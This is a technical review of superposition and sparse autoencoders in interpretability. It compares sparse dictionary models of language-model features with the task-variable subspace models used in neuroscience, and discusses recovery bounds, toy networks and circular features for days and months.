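A feature at right angles to all the others takes up one dimension. Two features pointing in opposite directions take up half a dimension each. Five features pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon take up two fifths each, or exactly two dimensions together. The total for all features can't exceed the number of dimensions.

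High-dimensional spaces allow far smaller overlaps than a plane. The Gemma autoencoders have 16,000 feature directions, and the layers they describe have 2,304 dimensions. For that many unit-length directions, a classical bound requires at least one pair to overlap by about 0.019 or more, an angle of 88.9 degrees or less. If the directions are random, a typical pair overlaps by only about 0.021, although the worst of the 128 million pairs reaches about 0.12. Small overlaps still add up. If 100 features are active with value 1 and each overlaps with a given readout by 0.021, with random signs, the interference is typically around 0.2. If all the signs agree, it is about 2.1, twice the size of the signal.

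### How many dimensions recovery needs

Whether overlapping features can be recovered depends on the readout and on which inputs it must handle. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activity is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a fixed weighted sum of the activity also recovers each feature's value.

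Linear representation alone allows many features to be stored in few dimensions. Given the dictionary, sparse optimisation finds, for each $x$, the feature values with the smallest total magnitude whose weighted directions add up to $x$. It can recover K features, of which at most k are active, from on the order of $k \log(K/k)$ dimensions, provided that every small group of directions is close to perpendicular, so that different sparse combinations stay well apart. Shi and colleagues stress that this condition is a requirement on the dictionary as well as on the readout. Suitable random dictionaries meet it, but we cannot assume that a trained network's dictionary does.

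Linear accessibility requires more dimensions. Garg and colleagues show that on the order of $k^2 \log K / \varepsilon^2$ dimensions are enough for one linear map to recover every combination of k active features with an error below $\varepsilon$. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than $\varepsilon/k$, then k active features can't add up to an error of $\varepsilon$, even if their contributions all have the same sign. Halving the allowed overlap takes four times as many dimensions, which is why the bound contains $k^2/\varepsilon^2$.

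They also prove that no linear map can do much better, even if its readout weights differ from the feature directions. The overlaps between each set of readout weights and each feature direction form a K-by-K table. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, but its rank is at most N. A low-rank table with such a diagonal must have large off-diagonal entries, whatever the weights. With too few dimensions, there are so many of these entries that at least one feature receives interference from 2k others. The interference from at least k of those has the same sign, so an input containing these k features pushes the error past $\varepsilon$.

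*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that the square of $k$ is needed only to cover the worst case. For random directions and any given set of active features, interference terms of opposite sign mostly cancel, so on the order of $k \log K$ dimensions are enough for a linear readout to succeed with high probability.

| Readout | Order of dimensions | What the guarantee covers |
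|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | $k \log(K/k)$ | Exact recovery of every k-sparse input, for a suitable known dictionary |
| One linear map, typical input | $k \log K$ | Errors below $\varepsilon$ with high probability, for random directions |
| One linear map, every input | $k^2 \log K$ | Errors below $\varepsilon$ for every k-sparse input with values from −1 to 1 |

These formulas leave out constants, which matter a lot at realistic sizes. Suppose 100 of 16,000 features are active and the allowed error is one half, about the most that still lets a threshold separate 0 from 1. Without its constant, the first formula gives about 500 dimensions. Vompa's explicit bound for typical inputs, without noise and with a 1% chance of failure, gives about 12,000. The random construction that Garg and colleagues use for the worst case would need about 1.5 million. That last guarantee is useless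 here, because 16,000 dimensions are enough to give every feature its own.

The proof that a nearly quadratic number of dimensions is necessary also has conditions. Garg and colleagues require K to exceed $5k^3/\varepsilon^2$, which is 20 million features in this example. Shi and colleagues require k to be at most on the order of $\log K$. The theorems therefore neither rule out nor guarantee a good linear readout of 100 active features from a Gemma layer.

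Garg and colleagues also find that adding a bias and an activation function to the linear readout barely raises the number of features a layer can store. Their theorem requires the readout to work on every sparse input. The ReLU in the two-feature example helped only on average, because it fails when both features are active and cancel, and that input is rare.

Storing features is also easier than computing with them. For a fixed number of active features, the number that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Shi and colleagues contrast this with Adler and Shavit's result on networks that compute new features of the form "both A and B". If a network design with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision must be able to compute any ordered list of such features by changing only its weights, the list can have at most on the order of $N^2/\log N$ entries. A particular computation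 may need a smaller network than this limit implies, but the exponential figure is a poor guide to how many features a network can compute with.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

The recovery theorems assume a known dictionary. For a trained network, researchers have to estimate the dictionary from recorded activity, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It computes

$$\hat{z} = \sigma(Ux + b), \qquad \hat{x} = D\hat{z} + c$$

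where $U$ contains the readout weights, $D$ contains the reconstruction weights, $b$ and $c$ are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is a ReLU or a similar function. The entries of $\hat{z}$ are the latents, and each column of $D$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. As in dPCA, one set of weights reads the activity and another rebuilds it. But an SAE has no labels, and its middle layer is wider than the activity vector.

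Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise the average, over a large collection of activity vectors, of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\hat{z}_i|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active latents, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Counting the active latents would be a more direct penalty, but Barez and colleagues explain that the count almost never changes when a weight changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The columns of $D$ must also have a fixed length. Otherwise the SAE could shrink the latents and lengthen the columns to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without reducing the number of active latents.

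The penalty on magnitude makes the SAE underestimate a latent's value even when it has the right direction. Suppose one latent with a unit-length column should have the value 1. The loss is then $(1 - \hat{z})^2 + \lambda \hat{z}$, which is smallest at $\hat{z} = 1 - \lambda/2$.

The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the k largest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero. Researchers choose k directly, and Barez and colleagues report common values from 32 to 150. In very wide SAEs, many latents also die, meaning they stop responding to any input. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of latents died in large TopK SAEs without countermeasures. Researchers cut this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents by starting the readout weights as a copy of the reconstruction weights and training the dead latents on whatever the others failed to reconstruct.

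An ordinary SAE processes each input in one pass through a linear map and a threshold. This takes much less compute than running a sparse optimisation for each input, but it is a weaker way to recover values. Shi and colleagues describe an argument for this restriction, which is that the network itself may be unable to use a feature if recovering it takes an iterative search. They add that this is untested. Vompa takes the opposite view, noting that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can in principle carry out such searches. Transformers could therefore hold features packed too densely for a standard SAE to recover.

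An SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the active features. The readout in the two-feature example is a tiny SAE, with readout and reconstruction weights of 1 and −1. When both features are active, $x$ is 0, so both latents are 0 and the SAE reconstructs $x$ perfectly while missing both features.

### What a latent looks like in a language model

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At any one token, roughly 100 of a Gemma SAE's latents are active, about 0.6% of the total.

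Latents are unlabeled, and *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to interpret them. Researchers can collect the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and look for what they have in common, or they can change the activity along its direction and see how the model's output changes. Many latents respond selectively to a recurring pattern in the text, such as a topic, a grammatical role or a particular word.

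Latents often match their labels imperfectly, partly because of the sparsity objective. Suppose one latent activates on words that begin with a certain letter, and another on one particular word that does. Using both for that word incurs a larger sparsity penalty than using only the specific one, so training can stop the general latent from activating there. Someone who labelled the general latent from the examples that activate it most strongly would not notice the exception.

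Researchers choose the number of latents before training. According to Barez and colleagues, they usually set it to a multiple of the number of dimensions, with reported multiples from about 2 to 16. An SAE with 16,000 latents returns 16,000 directions regardless of how many features the network has, so the count doesn't show whether any of them are the network's own features.

### From early results to the present scale

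The first SAEs for language models used a ReLU and a penalty on magnitude. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues showed that this design could produce interpretable latents. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues described an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The SAE had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were ever active. Barez and colleagues conclude from work in this period that many latents respond to a single concept much more cleanly than individual units do, and that changing some latents alters the model's behaviour.

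The open collections have also grown. Shi and colleagues count more than 400 SAEs in Gemma Scope, Google's 2024 release for its Gemma 2 models. It came with a warning that many latents probably overlap, so 30 million latents would not mean 30 million distinct features. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer and sub-layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

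Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, even as it releases more of them. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They note that SAE-like methods can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so finding such features does not confirm it. They recommend SAEs mainly for exploring what a model represents, and consider supervised methods more direct when researchers already know which concept they want to find.

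### Sparse features, fixed directions and one dictionary

dPCA is hard to use with many variables mainly because it requires labels and data for every combination of variable values. The dictionary model requires neither, but it makes strong assumptions about the features.

The features must be sparse, but a task variable such as the monkey's decision has a value on every trial, which puts it close to the $p = 1$ end of the two-feature example. An SAE can still give such a variable its own latent, but on every input that latent will take up one of the k active places in a TopK SAE, or add to the loss in an SAE with a magnitude penalty.

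Rare features can also interfere with each other if they tend to occur together. Suppose both features in the example still have a probability of 0.01, but each is active half the time the other is. Both are then active on one input in 200 instead of one in 10,000, and the ReLU readout explains only about half the variance of each. Opposite directions therefore suit features that rarely occur together. Features that often occur together, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions that reinforce each other, though this could make an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July" harder to read.

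Each feature must also have one direction and one value that scales it. Features that vary along a curve, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, do not fit this format.

Finally, the same dictionary must work for all inputs. A feature has to keep the same direction in every context, or the SAE needs a separate atom for each version of it. In the fingertip experiment, the direction for the first vibration rotated somewhat during the delay. dPCA grouped its several components under the label "stimulus", but nothing in an SAE would group them. A dictionary also describes only the layer it was trained on, so it can miss a feature that forms across several layers. If any of these assumptions fails, an SAE still returns a reconstruction, and the reconstruction alone does not show which one failed.

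## The case that both describe one representation at different levels of task richness

The sparse features of the dictionary model and the ever-present variables of the subspace model may differ because of the inputs, not the network. For example, vibration frequency has a value on every trial of a monkey experiment only because the experimenter vibrates the monkey's fingertip each time, while most of the monkey's day contains no such vibration. Task richness is the number of things that vary independently in the inputs and behaviour during a recording. On the reconciling view, a brain area or model layer always holds a large dictionary of sparse features, but a task with little richness changes so few of them, in so few combinations, that a handful of subspaces describes the resulting activity.

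This view holds only if one can rewrite task variables as dictionary atoms, a narrow experiment hides most other features, and a single network can fit both descriptions.

### Rewriting a task variable as atoms

A variable with V values, such as the six frequencies of the first vibration, has V average population responses, one for each value. Subtracting the mean of these V responses from each one leaves V directions that add up to zero, so they span at most V − 1 dimensions. The same V directions can serve as atoms, with exactly one active on each trial, at value 1.

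For the fingertip task, this gives six stimulus atoms and two decision atoms, with two of the eight active on each trial. The eight atoms span at most 5 + 1 = 6 dimensions, so the dictionary is overcomplete for that subspace, though not for the space of all 832 neurons. Every atom still belongs to a named variable.

The overlap between atoms does not disrupt the readout. Suppose the six stimulus atoms have length 1 and are equally far apart. They then point to the corners of a simplex, the counterpart of a triangle or tetrahedron in any number of dimensions, and any two overlap by −1/5. When the third stimulus is present, its own readout is 1 and the other five are −1/5, and a ReLU sets those five to zero. By the earlier measure of how much room a feature takes up, each stimulus atom uses 5/6 of a dimension and each decision atom uses half of one, for a total of six dimensions.

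But this overcompleteness is slight. Adding 1/5 to each stimulus readout and multiplying by 5/6 also gives 1 for the right stimulus and 0 for the others, so the readout needs no nonlinear step. Elhage and colleagues call the simplex, in a sense, the "minimal possible superposition". A variable that uses all of its V − 1 dimensions has V/(V − 1) atoms per dimension, which is never more than two. The Gemma autoencoders have about seven, so relabelling ordinary task variables cannot produce dictionaries like theirs.

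Some variables apply only to some inputs. For example, "which Germanic language" has a value only when the text is in a Germanic language. If two such variables rarely apply to the same input, their subspaces can overlap much more, because activity in one rarely disturbs the other. The reconciling view therefore holds only if natural inputs contain many of these conditional variables. Adding more variables of the kind experimenters use would not be enough.

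Language models seem to represent some conditional variables in this format. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that languages of the same family sit at the corners of a simplex-like figure, which is three-dimensional for the Germanic languages. The dimension alone is weak evidence, because any four points that do not lie in one plane form a tetrahedron. It is more interesting that the whole figure is roughly perpendicular to the direction for the Germanic family, since that direction could mark when the variable applies. The paper measures angles with a modified inner product, chosen so that concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular.

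### Separate atoms or joint atoms

Eight atoms are enough only if the effects of stimulus and decision add. If they interact, a complete dictionary may need an atom for each combination, such as "third frequency and left". That makes 12 atoms in up to 11 dimensions, with exactly one atom active at a time.

Elhage and colleagues discuss the same choice for sixteen items made from four shapes and four colours. A population could have one neuron for each item, four neurons for shape and four for colour, or four neurons whose on–off patterns number the items from 1 to 16. They point out that people call the last two codes "distributed", although the eight-neuron code separates independent features and the four-neuron code stores more items than it has neurons.

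In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained networks tend to use separate or joint codes. They generated sequences from five hidden processes running side by side. At each step, the five outputs together determined which of 432 tokens appeared, and nothing about a token showed that it had parts. Tracking one process takes two dimensions, so separate codes for all five need 10, while a joint code for every combination of the processes' three-dimensional states needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$.

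After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's activity. The two leading dimensions for each process were nearly perpendicular to those for the others. The main models had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint code, but models with 480 gave similar results. Researchers apply sparse dictionaries most often to transformers, yet these transformers learned something very like the subspace model when their training data had five underlying variables.

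The rewriting into atoms has a problem in these same networks. They track probabilities, so when the input leaves it unclear which of three states a process is in, the activity lies inside a triangle instead of at a corner. A belief of 70%, 20% and 10% is a weighted average of the three corners, with all three atoms active at once. Exactly one atom is active only when the network assigns all the probability to one state. Shai and colleagues suggest that such features, which are dense within their subspaces, may help explain why some SAE latents are active so often.

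### Twelve conditions fill at most eleven dimensions

Suppose that a brain area holds thousands of features. Its average activity in condition $c$, at one moment of the trial, is

$$\bar{x}_c = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \bar{z}_{ic}\, w_i$$

where $\bar{z}_{ic}$ is the average value of feature $i$ in that condition. Twelve conditions give 12 such averages. Subtracting their mean leaves 12 vectors that add up to zero, and these span at most 11 dimensions, however large K is and however many neurons the experimenter records. The stimulus can account for 5 of the 11, the decision for 1, and the interaction for (6 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 5.

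This ceiling applies only to trial averages at any one moment. Directions can change during a trial, so averages from different moments can together span more than 11 dimensions, which is how dPCA can return 15 components from 12 conditions.

In the formula, those of the thousands of features that do not depend on the condition end up in the baseline or the noise. The rest blend together, because the difference between two conditions is the sum of the directions of all features whose averages differ, each weighted by the size of its difference. If the right button always meant the same answer, features for the answer, the planned movement and the expected feel of the button would change together, and dPCA would return their weighted sum as a single decision direction. The experimenter would have to swap the buttons on some trials to separate the answer from the movement.

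A language model would look just as simple under the same analysis. If the 12 conditions were 12 kinds of prompt, the average activations would span at most 11 of the 2,304 dimensions in a Gemma layer. If the effects were purely additive and each variable had six values, it would take 461 variables to span the whole layer.

Finding a few subspaces in a narrow task is therefore weak evidence against a large dictionary. It is equally weak evidence for one, because a population that could represent only those 11 dimensions would produce the same averages. In the object memory task, neural activity reached the maximum dimensionality that the 24 conditions allowed, so the task could not show whether the neurons could represent more dimensions. But this limit cannot explain why the neurons Wójcik and colleagues recorded separated the conditions less well after training, because the number of conditions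 stayed the same.

### One toy network that fits both descriptions

The ceiling shows only that a narrow experiment could fail to reveal a large dictionary. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network where this would happen. The network had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions. The features came in two sets of ten, and the features in each set were either all present or all absent. The network gave the ten features within each set nearly perpendicular directions but let directions from different sets overlap.

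An experimenter using only inputs from one set would find ten features in ten dimensions and no sign of superposition, and PCA would be a reasonable method. With inputs from both sets, the experimenter would need an overcomplete dictionary of 20 directions to describe the same layer. This example supports the reconciling view better than the experiment with five hidden processes does, because the network stays the same and only the inputs change.

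Elhage and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real networks. They also warn that a description that works for a narrow set of inputs is not enough to support claims about a model's general behavior.

Task richness during training can also change which features a network has. In another of their toy networks, six features formed three pairs, and the two features in a pair always appeared together. When each pair was present on about 5% of inputs or less, the network stored all six features separately. As the pairs became more common, it began to merge each pair's two directions into one, and with pairs present on at least half of inputs, its solution was close to PCA. If animals learn in a similar way, months of training on one task could reduce the number of features in their brains. The low dimension would then be real, and a richer recording would not uncover the missing features.

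### What Klindt and colleagues join together

Other researchers have also argued that the two fields study related things. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats polysemanticity and mixed selectivity as similar notions and proposes them as a shared case study. The most developed attempt to connect the fields comes from Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*. They argue in three steps:

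1. A network trained to classify its inputs recovers the underlying variables of the data, up to a linear mixing.
2. If those variables are sparse, compressed sensing (the theory behind the $k \log(K/k)$ bound) gives conditions under which sparse coding can undo the mixing.
3. Since nobody knows the true variables of real data, tests of how well people can interpret the results have to stand in for them.

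An earlier version of the argument, *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the linear mixing with a vision model. Adding the model's activity for a picture of an elephant to its activity for a picture of a pink ball gives a result close to its activity for a picture of both. Across ten further examples, this additivity was statistically significant in the model's activity but not in the pixels.

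The first two steps rely on different assumptions. The theorem behind step 1 assumes as many underlying variables as dimensions in the representation, and many results of this kind also assume dense variables. Step 2 assumes sparse variables that outnumber the dimensions. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both differences, which leave the linear format unproved in the case where superposition matters.

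In the third step, they describe a 2012 study in which Murphy and colleagues compared a dense decomposition of word vectors, similar to PCA, with a sparse one. The two did about equally well at predicting people's behaviour and brain scans, but on a test of interpretability, precision was 46% for the dense decomposition and 92% for the sparse one. A sparse description can thus be much easier to understand without predicting the brain any better. Their argument does not stress this point, but it bears on the choice between models because it means that interpretability alone cannot show that the brain uses sparse parts.

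In the 2025 version, Klindt and colleagues apply their framework to an old debate in neuroscience over whether single neurons or whole populations represent features. They ask why population codes are common in motor control but seem rarer in visual areas. They make no argument about task-variable subspaces or demixing. Their framework could include a stimulus and a decision among its underlying variables, but they do not claim that a narrow task turns a sparse dictionary into a few subspaces.

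### Variables that are always present

Shi and colleagues object that task variables, unlike sparse features, have a value on every trial. Rewriting the variables as atoms only partly answers this objection. A stimulus atom is inactive on five of six trials and a decision atom on half, whereas the average Gemma latent is inactive on more than 99% of tokens. The stimulus atoms are easy to recover because no two are active on the same trial, not because they are rarely active.

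Elhage and colleagues consider co-occurrence the main difference between their work and the neuroscience they had read. A network that represents only one item at a time can tolerate extreme overlap, but a network that may have to represent all its items at once needs a code without superposition. Their example of the first case is reaching for targets so far apart that an animal can reach only one at a time. Their example of the second is visual neurons that encode spatial frequency, the fineness of a pattern, because white noise contains every frequency at once.

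The fingertip task combines the two cases. Its six stimuli never occur together, but every trial has both a stimulus and a decision. On this reasoning, a good code would let the stimulus atoms overlap with each other while keeping the stimulus subspace perpendicular to the decision subspace. The toy networks followed the same pattern, representing mutually exclusive features in opposite directions and features that occurred together in perpendicular ones. This argument is the strongest reply to the objection because it derives the subspace model's layout from the dictionary model's principles. The near-right angles that Kobak and colleagues measured are consistent with it, but could also be due to chance.

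Overlap between variables that are always present measurably reduces how accurately they can be recovered. According to Shi and colleagues, Orhan and Ma (2015) studied the recovery of two stimuli from neurons that each respond to a weighted average of the two. This mixing reduced accuracy more than either halving the neurons' gain or doubling the variance of their spike counts relative to the mean would. For independent neurons, the loss depends on how similar the population's response to a small change in one stimulus is to its response to a small change in the other.

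A linear example shows why. Suppose two features have directions of length 1 that overlap by $\rho$, and every neuron has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The best unbiased linear estimate of the first feature, for any value of the second, has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

This is a third higher at $\rho = 0.5$ than for perpendicular directions, and more than five times as high at $\rho = 0.9$. A threshold can avoid much of this increase when the second feature is usually zero, but Orhan and Ma considered only unbiased and linear estimates of variables that always have a value. Their result is therefore evidence against treating a neuron with mixed selectivity as an example of efficient packing, but not against superposition of sparse features. They suggest that mixing may instead suit tasks that require computing a function of the stimuli, such as comparing them, though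 they did not derive this benefit.

In neuroscience, *A Probabilistic Palimpsest Model of Visual Short-term Memory* (Matthey, Bays and Dayan, 2015) also models several items at once, with a single population coding for all of them and for several features of each. This creates a problem that does not arise with one item per trial. Klindt and colleagues note that the atoms for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" add up to the same total for a blue triangle with a red square as for a blue square with a red triangle. A network that has to tell these scenes apart needs joint atoms or some other way to record which colour belongs to which shape. A richer task can therefore require new kinds of features as well as more of the old kind.

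### Values that have an order

Vibration frequency is graded, so the third frequency lies between the second and the fourth, but a list of six atoms does not contain this order. If the population's activity rises in equal steps with frequency, the six averages lie on one line. An SAE with fixed-length atoms would need only two directions for them, one for above average and one for below, and the latent's value would give the frequency. Under the translation, the number of atoms for a graded variable depends on how finely the experimenter samples it. Using 60 frequencies instead of 6 would give 60 atoms, with no change in the representation.

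If the averages lie on a curve, neighbouring values have similar directions, and one can recover the order of the values from the overlap between their atoms. Shai and colleagues found such overlap in their transformers, where inputs that lead to similar predictions produce closer activity within a subspace. In the simplexes in *When Language Representations Interact*, distances also vary with how similar the languages are. Treating all overlap as interference between unrelated features would miss these relationships, whereas keeping each variable's subspace whole preserves them.

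### Predictions that separate the two views

If the models are rivals, at most one of them identifies the parts that the network uses. The following tests would distinguish that case from one in which both models describe the same representation at different levels of task richness.

| Test | One representation | Rival models |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a dictionary to rich data, then find task-variable directions in the same units during a narrow task | A few atoms add up to each task-variable direction | Task-variable directions need as many atoms as random directions do |
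| Add more conditions | Dimension keeps rising with the ceiling | Dimension levels off well below the ceiling |
| Separate things that the task always changed together | The old direction splits into several whose weighted sum it was | The old direction stays whole |
| Compare the angles between features with how often they occur together | Features that occur together are nearly perpendicular, and those that exclude each other overlap more than chance | Angles have no relation to co-occurrence |
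| Predict held-out activity with a sparse dictionary and a dense subspace model of equal size | The dictionary pulls ahead only as the inputs become richer | The same model does better at every level of richness |

Some of these results would be ambiguous on their own. The reconciling view requires dimension to rise, but neurons with varied nonlinear responses could also produce that rise without any sparse features. In the first test, the comparison with random directions is essential because a dictionary with seven atoms per dimension can approximate many directions fairly well. The angles would be stronger evidence, because independent random weights would make most directions nearly perpendicular regardless of which features occur together.

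Most of the tests require measuring the same units in both narrow and rich conditions, which is difficult with neurons recorded in separate sessions but easy with a language model. Researchers could vary one factor while holding the others fixed, and repeat this for many settings of the others, as Shai and colleagues did to find their subspaces. As Shi and colleagues describe, Makelov and colleagues have already built a dictionary for one narrow language task from the average activity for each labelled value, and its atoms are the ones specified by the translation.

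## The case that neither a single direction nor a single variable is the right unit

A third view holds that it is a mistake to describe a layer's activity with one list of components that looks short when the inputs are narrow, as the reconciling view does. Different parts of a network may read the same activity in incompatible ways, or the smallest meaningful component may have several dimensions and a shape.

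### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues for the first possibility with an imaginary language model. The model has 1,000 animal features, each with its own direction, but these directions all lie in a subspace spanned by 50 attribute directions, such as size, furriness and tail length. The animal features are sparse, because a text rarely mentions more than a few animals, while the attributes are dense, because every animal has some size and some amount of fur.

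Some of the model's circuits (groups of weights that carry out one computation) use the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others use the attribute directions, for example to infer that a furry animal in the room may bother people with allergies. The size direction might also represent the sizes of houses and economies.

In a version with three attributes and four animals, each attribute is an axis, and each row of the table is an animal's vector.

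| Animal | Size | Furriness | Tail length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hippo | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Hamster | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Lizard | −1 | −1 | 1 |

When the text mentions a lion, $x$ is (1, 1, 1). A circuit that reads the three axes gets 1, 1 and 1. A circuit that detects an animal can use that animal's vector divided by 3 as its weights. The lion detector then gives 1, and the other three animal detectors each give −1/3, which a ReLU sets to zero. Simple readouts therefore recover all seven values from three dimensions.

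The trouble starts when one tries to write $x$ as a weighted sum of all seven directions, using the values that the readouts return. The lion contributes (1, 1, 1), and the three attributes together contribute (1, 1, 1) again. With $a_i$ and $w_i$ for the animals' values and directions, and $c_j$ and $u_j$ for those of the attributes,

$$x = \sum_i a_i w_i = \sum_j c_j u_j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sum_i a_i w_i + \sum_j c_j u_j = 2x$$

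Halving every value corrects the sum, but then no value matches what the circuits read. The same is true of the full dictionary of 1,050 directions.

A sparse autoencoder would learn the animals as its atoms. If all directions have length 1, one animal atom with value 1 reconstructs an animal, whereas the attributes need 50 values whose magnitudes sum to about 5.6 for a typical random direction. But describing the model in terms of animals makes the attribute circuits unreadable. In the small version, "size" becomes lion plus hippo minus hamster minus lizard, and in the full version it has 1,000 connections. If attributes are used instead, the animal circuits become hard to read, because every circuit about elephants has 50 connections.

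The subspace model does not solve the problem either. Given "which animal" as a task variable, dPCA could find the 50-dimensional subspace, but that subspace contains infinitely many directions and does not determine which 1,000 the model uses for animals. Nor does it determine the attribute axes, because any rotation of them spans the same subspace.

Two random directions in 50 dimensions typically overlap by $1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.14, although the largest overlap among the nearly 500,000 pairs of animals would be about 0.6. An animal and an attribute also typically overlap by about 0.14. In the dictionary model, this overlap is interference caused by packing many directions into the space, but here it carries information, because the elephant's overlap with "size" encodes the fact that elephants are large.

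### Whether a better decoder would help

One objection from compressed sensing is that sparse optimisation can recover feature values from an overcomplete dictionary, so having 1,050 directions in 50 dimensions should not be an obstacle in itself. Bushnaq answers that the attributes are not sparse, and that choosing a different solution would not help. The recovery theorems apply to values whose weighted directions add up to $x$. For the values that the circuits read, the weighted directions add up to $2x$, so no decoder can return all of them as the coefficients of one dictionary.

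Other critics reply that the attributes are then the real parts, and an "elephant" is only a common combination of them. They add that such a model could not tell an elephant from a rabbit with identical attributes. Bushnaq partly agrees. The model cannot set a rabbit's attributes to arbitrary values, but it can add a few attribute directions to the rabbit's vector, and the circuits that store facts about rabbits will still respond. He thinks a description in terms of attributes alone would hide the circuits that respond to elephants, much as a description in terms of single units does.

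He also offers a variant in which animals occupy 100 dimensions, 50 for attributes and 50 for an arbitrary label. This seems less damaging to dictionaries than he suggests. A dictionary of 1,000 labels and 50 attributes would reconstruct $x$ without counting anything twice, and it would return both sets of values. But an SAE would be unlikely to learn that dictionary, because using one atom for the whole animal is sparser than using a label plus 50 attributes.

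How strong the example is therefore depends on whether trained networks keep labels separate from attributes. Bushnaq expects arrangements like his to be common because he sees no obvious reason for a network's circuits to share one set of directions, but he gives no example from a trained model.

A related problem affects sparse features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal sparse dictionary must meet. One is that no feature is active only when another is. "Elephant" is active only when "mammal" is, so even if a network has both features, the optimal dictionary cannot keep both in that form. It tends to split the broad feature into narrower ones. The absence of a broad latent from an SAE is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks that feature.

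### Circles for days and months

The second possibility is that some features need several dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when this is so. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Otherwise it is irreducible. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, and the atoms for different dog breeds might never be active together. The six stimulus atoms of the fingertip task are reducible because they are never active together.

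Real data rarely meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues score how closely each feature meets them. They grouped the atoms of SAEs for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters by the angles between them, and rebuilt the activity from one cluster at a time. Three clusters, one each for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century, showed their items in order around a circle. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility, respectively. They found few other interpretable examples and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

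To test whether models use the circles, the experimenters gave two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama solved 29 of 49 problems about days and 143 of 144 about months. They then fitted a circle to the activity at the word for the starting day, moved the activity to another day's position on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activity at that word. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 problems about days, so a model can have a circle without being able to do arithmetic with it.

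The intervention shows that two dimensions are enough to carry the day. It does not show that the points between Monday and Tuesday mean anything. Engels and colleagues found a hint that they do, because "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, followed this up in Llama 3.1 8B and found seven separate states:

- When they moved early-layer activity around the circle in equal steps, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between.
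- Changing the hour in the text moved the activity by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.
- Pushing the activity along the circle had almost no effect on the hour that the model predicted. An equally large push in a direction off the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours.
- In more than 30,000 excerpts of web text, the activity formed seven clusters and left the gaps between them empty.

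A list of seven atoms with one active at a time describes weekdays fairly well, but it leaves out the calendar order. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that this order is the interesting finding, because the superposition hypothesis predicts no important structure among feature directions beyond correlations. The same post also warns that circles may dominate the literature because two-dimensional shapes are easy to plot.

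### How ordinary features can form a circle

Correlated one-dimensional features can produce the same picture. Suppose each day has its own direction of length 1, neighbouring days have a dot product of 0.4 because they occur in similar contexts, and all other pairs are perpendicular. These seven directions are linearly independent, so a readout can isolate any day from the other six. Yet the first two principal components, which explain 58% of the variance, place the days in calendar order at the corners of a regular heptagon. More generally, if similarity depends only on distance around a cycle and falls with that distance, the leading components are a sine and a cosine, so the points lie on a circle when plotted in those components.

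A plot of a circle is therefore weak evidence that the circle is a unit of computation. Gupta and colleagues cite other research in which regularities in the data produce such shapes, and a case where a model represents a cyclic concept on a circle but does not use the circle to compute. The intervention on days is better evidence, but it is not decisive, because the heptagon in this example also gives each of the seven days a distinct position. Moving the activity within its plane could therefore change the answer even if the network reads seven separate features.

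### A curve that counts characters

Stronger evidence comes from a case where the network operates on the whole shape. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives a sequence of tokens with no page layout, so it has to track the number of characters since the last line break.

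The researchers averaged the activity for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. From a dictionary of ten million features, the researchers picked out ten that track the count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters, and two are active for most counts. Combining the active features reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks at the feature vectors.

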